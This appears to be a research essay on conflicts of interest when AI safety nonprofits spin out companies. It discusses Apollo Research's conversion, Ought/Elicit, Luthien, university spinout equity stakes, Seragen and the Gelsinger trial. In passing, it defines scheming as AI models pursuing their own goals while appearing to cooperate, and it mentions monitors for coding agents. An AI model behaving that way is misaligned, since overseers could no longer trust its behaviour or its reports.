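The proceeds of the sale belong to the charity, which must use them for charitable purposes. If the charity closes, its remaining assets must also go to such purposes. The IRS has refused exemption to a trust that would have returned its assets to its creator when it ended. A charity that disposes of more than a quarter of its net assets must report this on the IRS's *Schedule N (Form 990)* (2024). On the form, it must also answer questions about notifying the state attorney general and name any of its officers or directors who will own, run or work for the recipient. Attorneys general can influence a restructuring. Fortune reported that OpenAI's nonprofit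 decided to keep control of its company after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### Putting a price on research

Even a careful valuation may not prevent a long dispute. The Fifth Circuit's *Caracci v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2006) concerned a Mississippi family that ran three nonprofit home-nursing agencies. In 1995 the agencies transferred their assets to new companies that the family owned, which put the family on both sides of the deal. In return, the companies took on the agencies' debts. The IRS valued the assets at $18.5 million more than the debts and demanded over $250 million in taxes from the family and the companies. The Tax Court reduced the excess value to about $5 million and the taxes to about $70 million.

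The appeals court cancelled the whole bill eleven years after the transfer. The agencies had obtained two appraisals at the time showing that their debts exceeded the value of their assets. They had also looked for a hospital to buy them and found none. The IRS's expert had no experience in the industry and had spent a single day interviewing the agencies' finance chief.

This should not reassure AI founders too much. The agencies had lost money for years and got nearly all their income from public programmes that left them no way to make a profit, so a low valuation was easy to believe. A safety institute's software may never have made money either, but investors may pay a great deal for it because they expect demand to grow.

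The experts on both sides of the case agreed that there are three standard ways to value a business: by the income it will produce, the cost of replacing its assets, and the prices of similar businesses. For new software, these can give very different answers. Suppose a charitable institute's monitor would cost $1 million to rebuild, and investors have offered to put $5 million into a new company, which they value at $20 million including that $5 million. They are valuing everything else in the company at $15 million. Some of that is the founders' future work, which the charity doesn't own, so it can't claim the full amount. But a price of $1 million would probably be far too low. The charity's directors should show the valuer the investors' offer and ask how much of the $15 million depends on what the charity is selling.

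### Apollo Research's conversion

Apollo Research began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations for a project and often employs its staff and owns its assets. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor and becoming a PBC. Its main stated reason was that a nonprofit could not easily keep up with the growing demand for Apollo's research and evaluations.

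Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, then bought it from the nonprofit at that value. It also told its charitable funders in advance that it might convert, a possibility it had raised publicly since 2023. These are good practices, but the announcement omits details an outsider would need to judge the sale, including the price, the valuer's name, what Apollo bought, and who approved the sale for the nonprofit. According to Apollo, the buyer chose the valuer, so it matters whether someone independent checked the valuation for the seller. A fiscal sponsor's board could have done this check well, since its members usually don't work for the project.

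Apollo named its investors but did not disclose how much they invested or at what valuation. The venture firm 50Y led the first funding round, and other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The announcement mentions no shares for the nonprofit. If the nonprofit has none, it has no financial interest in Apollo's success, but it also won't benefit if its former work becomes very valuable, which makes the undisclosed price more important.

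The new company has a product arm separate from its research. By December 2026 the product was Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents that was still in development and was featured on Apollo Research's page *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. The separation can protect researchers from daily sales pressure, but the company still has an interest in what they find because both arms belong to it and share a chief executive.

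Philanthropists will continue to pay for part of Apollo's governance and research. According to the IRS guide, a charity may fund a for-profit company if it keeps control over how the company uses the money and ensures that the money serves charitable purposes. Both are harder when research and product teams share staff and computers. If a grant pays the full salary of an engineer who spends two days a week on the product, the donors are paying 40 percent of that salary for the investors' benefit.

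Apollo designated the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". The directors who hold them must be independent of the company and its funders, and their mandate is to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. He held one of the board's three votes at the time of the announcement. If the board grows to five, that share will fall to a fifth, and mission directors will hold a third again only when the sixth seat is filled. They can see internal information and object early, but without a veto they need other directors' support to block a decision. Apollo's announcement mentions no veto and does not explain who can appoint or remove them. Apollo described its work on governance as unfinished.

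The nonprofit's future was also unsettled. Apollo said it aimed to spend the nonprofit's remaining funds on its original mission, for example on building the field of AI evaluations or studying scheming, in which AI models pursue their own goals while appearing to cooperate. Grants to other organisations would be the simplest way. If the nonprofit used the money to buy research from the new company, it would again need independent directors to approve the price.

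### The argument for selling safety products

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, defended the strategy in a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means AI that can do safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. An AGI safety product must make such systems safer and make a profit. Hobbhahn thinks these products are a good idea only where customers will pay for the same things that reduce extreme risks.

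He gives two reasons to expect this in some areas, such as monitoring. He believes the first AGI systems will be built much like today's, so a company that learns to monitor current coding agents will learn something about monitoring more dangerous ones. He also argues that some everyday problems resemble the extreme ones. For instance, access controls that stop a dishonest employee may also stop an AI working against its owners. A company can improve its methods on common failures, for which it has plenty of data, and then apply them to rare ones.

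Hobbhahn also thinks safety work will need more money than nonprofits can easily raise. He expects an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and he guesses that venture investors move faster than philanthropists. He doesn't want to leave the market to purely commercial firms because they tend to respond to failures after they happen, and the worst AI failures must not happen even once. He would still keep theoretical research and most governance work in nonprofits.

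Hobbhahn himself warns that a company can get "pulled sideways" when a less useful product earns more. It might begin by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that they will pay more for tests of general ability or for environments in which to train their models. It might sell safety monitors and then adapt them to measure performance. Motivated reasoning makes this hard to notice, because there is nearly always an argument that the profitable choice will help safety later, for example by funding more safety research. Hobbhahn says that such arguments are sometimes true and that it is very hard to tell when.

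One reader of the essay, who was also considering building monitors, objected that a "safety monitor" may just make AI more reliable for businesses. Developers would then earn more and could build more powerful models sooner. The reader suggested asking whether a company that cared nothing for safety would build the same product. Hobbhahn replied that monitors were unlikely to advance the most capable models, since hundreds of people at the large developers already work full-time on advancing them. That reply addresses the concern about technical progress better than the one about revenue, which the reader then raised again.

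Another reader pointed out that successful start-ups often change direction at least once, and recommended building whatever sells and returning to safety with more capital. This may be good business advice, but it is almost exactly the reasoning Hobbhahn warns about. Founders who follow it need to decide in advance what would count as returning to safety and set a deadline for it, and someone without shares should judge whether they have done it.

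A third commenter asked why a company should become a PBC at all, since ordinary companies can already give up short-term profit if their managers argue that it will pay off later, and investors may like PBCs slightly less. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, replied that no early investor had seemed to care about its PBC status. The form appears to put founders at little disadvantage at first, perhaps because it also restricts them little.

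Hobbhahn argues plausibly that a safety company would do useful work, though he accepts that nobody has yet verified this in practice. His argument doesn't resolve the conflict of interest, because even if customers want exactly what makes AI safer, a company that sells monitors gains when its own researchers report that monitors work.

### Ought, Elicit and Luthien

Ought, a nonprofit that studied how AI could support good reasoning, made a similar move in 2023. It had built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. Its tax filing, shown in Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc*, described building Elicit as its current work, so donations had helped pay for the product. Ought sold the intellectual property to a new PBC, also called Elicit, which raised $9 million. Elicit reported more than 200,000 monthly users at the time.

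Ought (2023) disclosed more about the decision than Apollo did. Three directors with no interest in the new company, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, approved the sale with an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers. Tax data in ProPublica's *Ought Inc* show that Cotton-Barratt joined the board in May 2023 and that the founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, stepped down as chief executive that August, a month before the announcement. Ought kept shares in Elicit, so the charity will gain if the product succeeds.

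The finances are less clear, because the announcement gives no price or percentage. Ought's net assets fell from $5.7 million in February 2023 to just under $2 million a year later, although it reported a loss of only about $250,000. The summary figures don't explain the other $3.5 million. The cause may be ordinary, such as an accounting adjustment or a returned grant, but a short public account of the sale would have settled the question. Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit, and Ought expected to do very little for several years, so it had almost no research that its shares could bias.

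Luthien, a small AI safety group, began converting from a nonprofit to a PBC in 2026, at a much earlier stage. It had joined a start-up programme that required a for-profit structure, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax-deductible status. It wrote that grants moved too slowly for the coding agent market. Luthien discussed existing grants with each funder individually. Its charter allows for a mission director, but it had not filled the seat or set a deadline to fill it. Its founders held shares with extra votes.

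Luthien described a transfer of intellectual property as "not applicable" because its founders had assigned their inventions directly to the PBC when they incorporated it. Those assignments settle what the founders owed the company, but not whether the nonprofit already owned any of the work. Ownership can depend on the wording and timing of such agreements, as it did in Stanford's dispute with Roche. If the founders wrote code as employees of the nonprofit, the nonprofit would normally own the copyright, and the founders could not assign it to the PBC. To determine who owned the code, an outsider would need to know who employed the founders when they wrote it and what their grants required.

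### Errors to look for

The most obvious error is selling without an independent valuation. A valuation also gives little protection if it is out of date, if the buyer alone chose the valuer, or if the valuer didn't know that investors were about to put money into the company. A reviewer should compare the date of the valuation with the date of the first investment. If the company's value rose tenfold within a few weeks of the sale, the founders should be able to explain what they added in that time.

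Letting the same people negotiate for both sides is also a mistake. A founder who will own shares in the buyer wants a low price, and so do employees who have been promised jobs and stock options there. In a small nonprofit, these may be the only people who understand the technology. They can explain the software to the directors, but someone else must decide whether to sell it and for how much. If the board has no independent members, it should recruit some before the negotiations begin and give them their own lawyer.

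The third error can occur long before any sale, when a nonprofit spends grants on building what will become a private asset. Suppose a donor gives an institute $600,000 for public research on monitoring, and its staff spend the last six months of the grant on a customer dashboard for a company they plan to start. Even if the company later pays a fair price for the dashboard, the donor did not get the research. To avoid this, Hobbhahn suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration on the understanding that their money will become a donation if the project stays nonprofit and equity if it becomes a company. Without such an agreement, the institute should ask its funders for permission before the product work starts and record who worked on what.

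## Setting the size of the equity stake and deciding when to sell it

An institution that sells or licenses its work to a new company can ask for a fee, a royalty or shares. Shares suit companies that are short of cash. Ulrichsen, Roupakia and Kelleher (2022), in *Busting myths and moving forward*, surveyed the directors of 24 UK university licensing offices. Eight of 23 universities typically charged no royalty if they received equity, so that the company could keep its cash.

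UK universities also have a legal reason to ask for something in return, because most are charities and charity law requires them to recover the full cost of any asset they use for commercial ends. Shares can also repay them for staff time, laboratory space and help in finding investors. Some universities take no shares when a company relies on know-how or has a social mission. Many AI safety spinouts would fit both descriptions, so an institute that took no equity in one would not be unusual.

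Each form of payment gives the institution a different financial interest in the company. Suppose an institute licenses a monitoring tool for a single fee of $500,000. Once the company has paid, the institute gains nothing more if the tool does well. With a 5 percent royalty on annual sales of $10 million, it would receive $500,000 a year, and a critical report that cut sales by a tenth would cost it $50,000 a year. If it held 10 percent of a company worth $100 million, a report that cut the company's value by a tenth would immediately cut the value of its stake by $1 million. Royalty income depends on sales of the licensed product, while the value of shares depends on what investors expect from the whole company, including products it hasn't built yet.

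Some licences combine these forms. A milestone payment is due when the company reaches a target, so the conflict is greatest just before then. One UK university negotiated exit fees that depended on the company's eventual sale price, which gives nearly the same incentive as owning shares.

### How much universities take

Published figures for university stakes vary partly because they measure different things. Companies usually reserve 10 to 15 percent of their shares for an incoming chief executive and a similar amount for future employees, which reduces the university's percentage. Where the university had contributed important inventions and resources, Ulrichsen and colleagues found a median founding stake of 33 percent before these reserves and 20 percent after them. Where it had contributed less, the medians were 10 percent and 5 percent.

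*Spinning out Success* (Ulrichsen and Roupakia, 2024) used internal records from 15 universities that produce about half of the UK's spinouts. The universities' median stake in companies that started from 2015 onwards was 20 percent. It was 25 percent in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology and 10 percent in software. Stakes had been falling, mainly at the universities that used to take the most.

The UK government also commissioned a review, partly because founders and investors complained about these stakes. The *Independent Review of University Spin-out Companies* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) recommends university stakes of 10 to 25 percent in life sciences companies and 10 percent or less in companies whose only intellectual property is software. Software usually needs less money and university support, and competitors can work around it more easily. The review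 reports that average stakes fell from about 25 percent to 18 percent over ten years, but founders said universities first asked for 34 percent on average, and more than a quarter said their university first asked for 50 percent or more.

*The Burden of University Stakes for Spin-Outs* (Hellmann, Mulla and Qian, 2025) reports that US universities typically take less than 10 percent of a spin-out's equity. DSIT found that many top UK universities do most of their deals at 5 to 15 percent, which it considers comparable to US terms after allowing for royalties and dilution. A 5 percent stake that early funding rounds can't dilute, plus a royalty, could be worth as much as a 15 percent stake without a royalty or protection from dilution.

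The 2025 paper gives a higher UK average of 31 percent, though the average fell from 33.2 to 24.4 percent over the period it covers. It counts only shares that the university and founders received without paying, and it leaves out companies in which the university held nothing. Its newest companies date from April 2021, so it probably overstates what universities take now.

Most universities earn little from these shares. In the 2021/22 academic year, UK universities made £86 million from selling shares and £244 million from licensing, according to DSIT. Together, these equalled 2.1 percent of their research spending. The six universities that spent most on research received about 60 percent of the income from share sales. An institute with one spinout should not budget for a sale that may never happen.

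### Whether large stakes deter investors

Founders may work less hard if someone else owns much of their company. Nando de Freitas, an Oxford professor who started an AI company in 2014, told Hellmann and colleagues that he saw no reason to give up half of it at the start. According to them, he resigned his professorship and joined DeepMind.

The economists turn this complaint into a simple model. A founder bears the full cost of the effort needed to raise money but receives only part of the value it creates. Each unit of effort raises the chance of funding by a fixed amount, r, while the cost of effort rises with its square. The founder therefore does best by choosing an effort of r(1 − α)x, where α is the university's stake and x is the company's value if it gets funded. If the university raises its stake from 10 to 30 percent, the founder's share falls from 90 to 70 percent, and effort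 falls by 22 percent.

Hellmann and colleagues collected ownership records for 649 UK spinouts that began between 2010 and 2021. Of those with above-median university stakes, 46 percent raised venture capital, compared with 39 percent of the rest. These raw figures seem to contradict the model, but universities may insist on larger stakes in their most promising companies, which could hide any harm the stakes do.

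To separate the two effects, the economists needed something that changed a university's stake without otherwise affecting the company's prospects. They used the average stake the same university had taken in other spinouts during the previous twelve months, in the same field where possible. Founders can point to a recent deal and ask for the same terms, so a company that follows several generous deals tends to get a better one, regardless of how good its technology is.

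*How does Equity Allocation in University Spinouts affect Fundraising Success* (Hellmann, Mulla and Qian, 2023), an early draft, estimated that a 10 percent larger university stake lowers a spinout's chance of raising venture capital by about 3 percent. The effect was stronger in less science-intensive companies, a group that included AI and IT, and was not statistically significant in engineering and biomedicine. The draft found no significant effect on the amount raised, the company's valuation or the chance of raising equity when all types of investor were counted together. It also estimated that universities create about 8 percent more spinouts when they cut their average stake by 10 percent.

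The 2025 version reports a much larger effect: a stake 10 percentage points lower raises the annual chance of getting venture capital by 8 to 10 percentage points. It also finds an effect on equity funding more broadly. The effect is concentrated at universities whose average stake was above 28.4 percent in the first year of data, and a larger stake made little difference elsewhere.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Only 42 percent of the companies had raised venture capital by October 2024, so a change of 8 to 10 percentage points a year would be very large. The main analysis drops 178 companies with no recent deal to compare, and past deals predict new stakes only moderately well. A university might also start giving founders more help when it lowers its stakes, which could explain the effect. The effect remained when the economists compared companies from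 the same university in the same year, although past deals then predicted stakes less well.

They also studied Imperial College London, which in 2017 began letting founders keep up to 95 percent of their companies. Its average stake fell from 40 to 19 percent, and its spinouts became more likely to raise venture capital. But Imperial was also reorganising its licensing office at the time, so the lower stakes may not fully explain the improvement in fundraising.

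Ulrichsen and Roupakia found only a weak relationship between the size of a university's stake and the size of a company's first investment. Their study did not correct for universities taking larger stakes in their best companies. But unlike Hellmann and colleagues, they could see the licence terms, which matter because a large stake with no royalty may suit a company better than a small stake with a high royalty. Hellmann and colleagues also studied a different outcome, whether companies raised venture capital.

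Neither study gives much reason to think that a stake of 10 percent or less would deter investors in a software company. A small stake also means that an AI safety institute starts with a smaller conflict of interest.

### How a shrinking stake can become a larger conflict

A small stake can still become very valuable. Suppose an institute with an annual budget of $10 million takes 10 percent of a new company worth $10 million. Three funding rounds then dilute existing owners by 20, 20 and 15 percent, leaving the institute with 5.44 percent. If the company is then worth $500 million, the stake is worth $27.2 million, nearly three times the institute's annual budget. If a fourth round dilutes the stake by another 20 percent at a company value of $5 billion, it is worth about $218 million, or almost 22 times the budget.

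| Stage | Institute's stake | Company's value | Value of stake | Years of budget | Loss if company's value falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 10% | $10m | $1m | 0.1 | $0.1m |
| After three rounds | 5.44% | $500m | $27.2m | 2.7 | $2.72m |
| After a fourth round | 4.35% | $5bn | $217.6m | 21.8 | $21.8m |

The institute's percentage stake in the company has fallen by more than half, but the value of that stake has grown more than 200-fold. At founding, a finding that took 10 percent off the company's value would have cost the institute about a junior employee's salary. After the fourth round, a finding that caused the same percentage drop would cost it more than two years' budget.

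Many policies focus on the percentage of a company that the institution owns. Georgia Tech says its research corporation should not hold enough equity to gain management power over a company. That limits control, which also depends on the votes attached to the shares, but it does not address the conflict of interest created by a 4 percent stake worth 20 years of the institution's spending. Ulrichsen and colleagues found that a university may lose its right to appoint a director or receive company information once its stake falls below 5 or 10 percent. The institution can therefore have less information about the company when its shares are most valuable.

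A better rule would compare the stake's value with the institution's budget after every funding round. The institute in the example could require a new review once its shares were worth three months of spending, or $2.5 million. A 5.44 percent stake would reach that value when the company was worth about $46 million.

These values are also less certain than they look. Investors often have the right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything, while universities usually hold ordinary shares without that right. Suppose investors had put $100 million into the company over the first three rounds, and a buyer then paid only $120 million for it. The investors could take their $100 million first, leaving $20 million. The institute owns a tenth of the remaining shares, so it would receive $2 million instead of the $6.5 million its 5.44 percent stake suggests. An institute that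 borrows or hires against the headline value of its shares could find itself unable to repay the loans or pay the staff.

### Boston University and Seragen

Boston University let its stake in Seragen grow too large for its finances. In 1987 it bought control of the biotechnology company, which was working on treatments for cancer and other diseases based on a university scientist's research. The Harvard Crimson reported that the university paid about $25 million for 68.3 percent. In the Boston Globe article *BU writes off $16m of Seragen stake*, Gosselin (1989) put the original investment at $26.2 million.

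The university paid all of Seragen's running costs because other investors feared losing their money and refused to contribute. By December 1989 the university was reportedly spending $800,000 to $1 million a month. Gosselin estimated that it had about $60 million in the company, more than twice the purchase price and about a third of the university's endowment and similar funds. If it had paid at that monthly rate since mid-1987, the total would have been $24 million to $30 million, which would explain most of the increase over the purchase price.

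The university was about to write off $16.4 million of its investment in Seragen. This would bring its recognised losses to more than $26 million, roughly what it had paid for the company. Henry Morgan, a retired dean of its business school and a major donor, said that every investment manager he had asked thought the investment was crazy. A university spokesman said Seragen had met or exceeded all its scientific and budgetary goals.

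According to The Harvard Crimson, ten of the trustees responsible for the university's investments bought shares in Seragen two months after the university took control of the company. Together they held only 0.4 percent of it, worth roughly $150,000 at the price the university had paid, but the shares gave them a personal reason to keep putting the university's money into Seragen.

The university's control caused further trouble when another drug company, Ligand, bought Seragen in 1998. Ligand offered about $75 million, less than the total owed to those entitled to be paid first. *Merger saved corp from bankruptcy but board still breached duties* (2006), a lawyer's summary of the resulting case, describes how Seragen's directors divided the money. The university controlled most of the board, and nobody negotiated for the small shareholders. A Delaware court accepted that Seragen had been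 close to bankruptcy but held that the university had received an unfairly large share.

The court awarded the minority shareholders $4.8 million plus interest, according to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Awards $4.8 Million, Plus Interest, to Minority Shareholders*. The final payment may have differed, because CVN's *Oliver v. BU* lists a settlement hearing in November 2007.

These accounts show how hard it is to stop funding a company after investing heavily in it, though none shows that the university's shares biased its research. Each new payment can seem necessary to protect the earlier ones, so before its first investment an institution should set a limit on everything it will put in, including loans and running costs. Only people with no shares in the company should be able to raise that limit. An AI safety institute should also count the staff and computing power it lends toward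 the limit. Two engineers who each cost $250,000 a year add $500,000 to its annual investment, even if it gives the company no cash.

### Rules for holding and selling shares

Taking no equity is the simplest remedy, but the company may be unable to pay cash, and a charity can't simply give its software to its founders' company. The institute could instead charge a fixed fee due later, such as $1 million once the company has raised $10 million. It would still want the company to reach that point, but it would gain nothing from any further rise in value. Some UK universities already let companies postpone royalties and milestone payments until they can afford them.

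If the institution does take shares, it can cap the value of its stake as well as the percentage. The institute in the example might decide never to hold more than $5 million of stock, which is half its annual budget. After the three funding rounds, it would have to sell $22.2 million of its $27.2 million stake. This works only if the institute can find a buyer, so it also needs a rule for when it can't. For example, it could stop testing the company's products until its stake is back under the cap.

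A research institute knows its findings before investors do. If it discovered a serious flaw in the company's monitor, it could sell its shares before publishing and leave the buyer with the loss, which would be unfair and possibly illegal. Even an innocent sale in the week before a bad report would look suspicious. An outside manager can decide when to sell without consulting the researchers, and can't time a sale around forthcoming reports without knowing about them.

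The manager of the stake must be separate from the institution. MIT Technology Review described a later Boston University fund for photonics companies as privately managed, but one of its three general partners was also the director of the university's Photonics Center. Even a separate manager leaves much of the conflict in place until the shares are sold. A politician's blind trust works because the trustee can sell the politician's original assets and buy others. But if an institute's trust holds shares in one private company and can't sell them, every researcher knows what is in it.

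The institution can also commit to selling all its shares at the first liquidity event, so that nobody can hold out for a better price. A liquidity event is the first real chance to turn shares into cash, such as a takeover, a stock-market listing or an offer from investors to buy existing shares. Alternatively, the institution can commit to a fixed schedule, such as selling a quarter of its original holding every six months after a listing. This reduces the risk of selling everything when the price is low, but some conflict of interest remains for 18 months after the first sale. The institution should put either rule in writing before anyone knows what the next study will find.

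The institute could also send the proceeds to a separate body with no say over the research, such as an independent charity that funds AI safety work elsewhere. The institute would then gain nothing from a favourable report. This works only if the charity does not give the money back to the institute as grants and the institute's leaders do not run the charity. Researchers may still want a charity they admire to receive more money, but that is a much weaker temptation than saving their own jobs.

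For most AI safety institutes, a deferred fixed fee is the best choice if the company will accept it. If not, the institute should take no more than 10 percent of the equity, give the shares to an outside manager, and require the manager to sell at every opportunity until the remaining shares are worth less than a set fraction of the institute's budget.

### The difficulty and cost of selling early

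Private shares have no public market, and shareholder agreements often let the company or other investors block a sale or buy the shares first. Buyers may also know little about the company's finances. They will be especially wary if the seller is a laboratory that tests the company's products, because they may suspect that the laboratory has found something wrong, so they may demand a large discount. At 25 percent off, the $27.2 million stake would bring in $20.4 million.

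An institute can wait a long time for a better opportunity to sell. Of the UK spinouts in Ulrichsen and Roupakia's study that began in 2015 or 2016, about 22 percent had been successfully taken over or listed on a stock market after seven or eight years. An institute should therefore negotiate its exit when it first receives the shares, while the company still needs something from it. It can ask for the right to sell part of its stake in each later funding round, and for a tag-along right, which lets it join a sale by the larger shareholders on the same terms. It should also get the company to agree in advance to a transfer of the shares to an outside manager or charity.

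Selling early can mean missing a large gain. If the institute sold its whole stake for $27.2 million and the company later reached $5 billion, it would have given up another $190.4 million. But most companies never come close to that value. If the company were certain to either reach $5 billion or become worthless, holding would beat selling on average only if the chance of success were above 12.5 percent. Even then, a cautious institute might prefer to sell, because $27.2 million would fund its work for almost three years and losing it all could mean laying people off. With shares in only one company, the institute also can't spread its risk like a university that holds shares in 100 companies and can wait for one big success.

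AI safety groups have an unusual reason to keep their shares. The shares would probably be worth most if AI advanced quickly, which is also when the groups might most need money for safety research. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, is in this position on a far larger scale. But rapid progress would also make an evaluator's findings more important, and that is a bad time for 20 years of its income to depend on them. If the founders want safety research to share in the gains, they can give the shares at the start to an independent charity, which would then bear the risk of holding them.

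## Deciding whether the institution may study a product it profits from

While an institution holds shares in a company, it must decide whether its researchers may test the company's products. US universities wrote most of their rules on this after Jesse Gelsinger died in a clinical trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in September 1999.

### The Gelsinger case

Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, a genetic disorder in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the body. Diet and drugs mostly controlled it. He joined a trial that used a disabled virus to carry a working copy of the OTC gene into volunteers' livers. The trial tested only whether the treatment was safe, so neither he nor the other 17 volunteers could expect to benefit. He received the highest dose on 13 September and died four days later from an extreme immune reaction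 to the virus.

James Wilson directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and was both the trial's sponsor and one of its investigators. He had also helped found Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries. According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, Wilson and his immediate family held 30 percent of Genovo in non-voting shares, and Penn held 3.2 percent. Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year, about 20 percent of its funding according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000).

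In August 2000, another company agreed to buy Genovo with its own stock. James Wilson's share was worth about $13.5 million at the time and Penn's about $1.4 million. Given their reported percentages, both figures imply a price of $44 million to $45 million for the whole company. The two probably made much less in the end, because the buyer's share price collapsed. But Wilson's stake had looked more valuable when Penn first considered it. In *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010) used internal Penn documents that implied his shares were worth $28.5 million to $33 million.

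In December 1994, years before the trial, Penn's licensing office asked the medical centre's conflict-of-interest committee to review Wilson's role in Genovo. Members asked how he could make unbiased decisions about research that might pay him, and whether his several roles would affect how the medical school divided its resources. The draft minutes of one meeting, but not the final minutes, also include a question about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died.

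In 1995 the committee let Wilson keep his stake but recommended that his shares carry no votes and that he stay off Genovo's scientific advisory board. Penn also made him give up the inventor's share of equity and royalties the university would otherwise have given him. These conditions reduced his control over the company but did not stop him from helping to design the trial and analyse its results, and his 30 percent stake could still gain or lose value with the outcome. They also did not address Penn's own shares. As *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* points out, Penn could have removed most of Wilson's conflict by making him sell his stake, but would still have had a conflict of its own under any deal that paid it for the virus.

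The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and review boards at two hospitals accepted the trial, and an advisory committee of the NIH voted 12 to 1 in favour, with four abstentions. The consent form disclosed to volunteers, in one sentence that gave no amounts, that Penn, Wilson and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome. Such a disclosure was very unusual at the time.

After Gelsinger's death, serious failures in the trial emerged. On the day of the infusion, his liver was working too poorly for him to qualify. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions severe enough that the researchers should have paused the trial, but they had not told the FDA promptly. They were also slow to report tests in which monkeys died after doses more than 15 times Gelsinger's, relative to body weight. A 1995 version of the consent form had mentioned monkey deaths, but the version Gelsinger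 signed did not. In January 2000 the FDA stopped all the institute's clinical trials.

Gelsinger's family sued and settled in November 2000 for an undisclosed sum. The federal government brought its own civil case, and the settlement terms appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). Penn agreed to pay $517,496, a little over a third of the paper value of its Genovo shares. Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where another of the investigators worked, agreed to pay $514,622. Wilson agreed not to sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years and accepted supervision of his other clinical work. The institutions and the three investigators did not admit the allegations and maintained that they had acted lawfully.

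### What the money caused and what people suspected

The government alleged that the researchers and their institutions had made false statements to the NIH, the FDA and the review boards, and had failed to obtain proper consent. None of the allegations the Justice Department listed concerned the shares. Steinbrook finds no evidence that the financial interests were related to the death, and Wilson said that money had not influenced any clinical decision.

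Jesse's father, Paul Gelsinger, disagrees. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, he wrote that the conflict committee "basically ignored" the financial interests of Wilson and the university, and that this blinded everyone to the dangers. The minutes do not support the first charge about Wilson, since the committee discussed his interests at length. It is a fairer criticism of how Penn handled its own stake. The second charge may be impossible to settle. Robin Fretwell Wilson argues that proof of influence will probably never exist in such cases unless the conflicted researcher confesses.

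The case is therefore weak evidence that equity makes trials more dangerous, though people often cite it that way. It is better evidence that equity makes it harder for an institution to defend itself. Researchers with no shares can also miss warning signs, but outsiders may accept that their mistakes were honest. Penn and Wilson could not convincingly answer the charge that they had pressed on for money, whether or not it was true.

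Penn's president asked an outside panel to review the institute. In its *Report of Independent Panel* (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2000), the panel concluded that it "may be ill advised" for a university or its investigators to hold equity in clinical trials, even if the shares had no practical effect. The panel also thought it unwise for bioethicists who help make decisions about a trial to report to one of its investigators. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who had advised on the trial, belonged to the department that Wilson chaired.

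### Reversing the burden of proof

The Association of American Universities (AAU) published the first broad recommendations in its *Report on Individual and Institutional Financial Conflict of Interest* (2001). They covered universities' shares and royalties as well as the holdings of senior officials. AAU advised universities to disclose such interests in every case, manage them in most cases, and prohibit the activity when the public interest or the university's own interest required it. When it announced the report, AAU (2001) noted that no federal regulation or guidance dealt with the subject.

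A year later the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) went further for research on people. William Danforth, who had chaired Penn's outside panel, also chaired the AAMC's Task Force on Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Research, which wrote *Protecting Subjects, Preserving Trust, Promoting Progress II* (2002). Its members included drug and device company executives, medical school deans and patient advocates. Even so, they agreed on all but one point in their two reports, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Human Subjects Research* in Issues in Science and Technology.

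The task force recommended a rebuttable presumption. An institution with certain kinds of financial interest in a study should not conduct it unless a committee finds compelling circumstances and approves a plan to manage the conflict. Those who want the institution to do the study must therefore justify it. In 1995, Penn's committee asked what conditions would make Wilson's arrangement acceptable. Under the presumption, a committee would first have asked why Penn had to run the trial, and without a good answer, the trial would have gone elsewhere or not happened.

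The task force also wanted institutions to separate research from investment. A dean or department head who oversees research on people should not also manage the institution's shares or license its inventions, and ideally a legally separate organisation should manage the investments. But the task force did not think separation was enough. A researcher with no say over the shares may still know about them, and outsiders may still doubt the result.

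In 2008 a joint committee of the AAMC and AAU urged all medical schools and major research universities to adopt policies on institutional conflicts of interest within two years, because many still had none. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine recommended that governing boards set up their own committees on these conflicts and that the NIH require institutions to report them.

Some experts think that a presumption in favour of eliminating conflicts is too harsh because it will hold up vital research, but Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argues that medicine should eliminate financial conflicts as far as possible. A complete ban would hold back research on diseases such as OTC deficiency, which affects about one person in 40,000 to 80,000, too few to attract most companies. The OTC trial depended on Wilson's research.

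A rebuttable presumption might not have stopped the Penn trial. The task force's example of a compelling circumstance is an early-stage trial that needs the expertise of the institution's investigators, and Penn could have argued that its trial qualified. But the task force would then have had the committee consider outside monitoring. Monitors with no stake in Genovo might have paused the trial when the earlier volunteers' livers reacted badly. Nobody can know whether they would have, but outside monitoring was more likely to help than another round of approvals before the trial began.

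### How the review works

The task force recommends a review whenever the institution will earn royalties from the product under study. It also recommends one if the institution has obtained, through licensing, any equity in a private company that sponsors the study, or more than $100,000 of equity in a public one. Private companies have no minimum, presumably because their shares have no reliable price. Officials' personal stakes can also start a review. The licensing office should tell the committee as soon as it intends to take shares, so that the committee knows before anyone designs a study.

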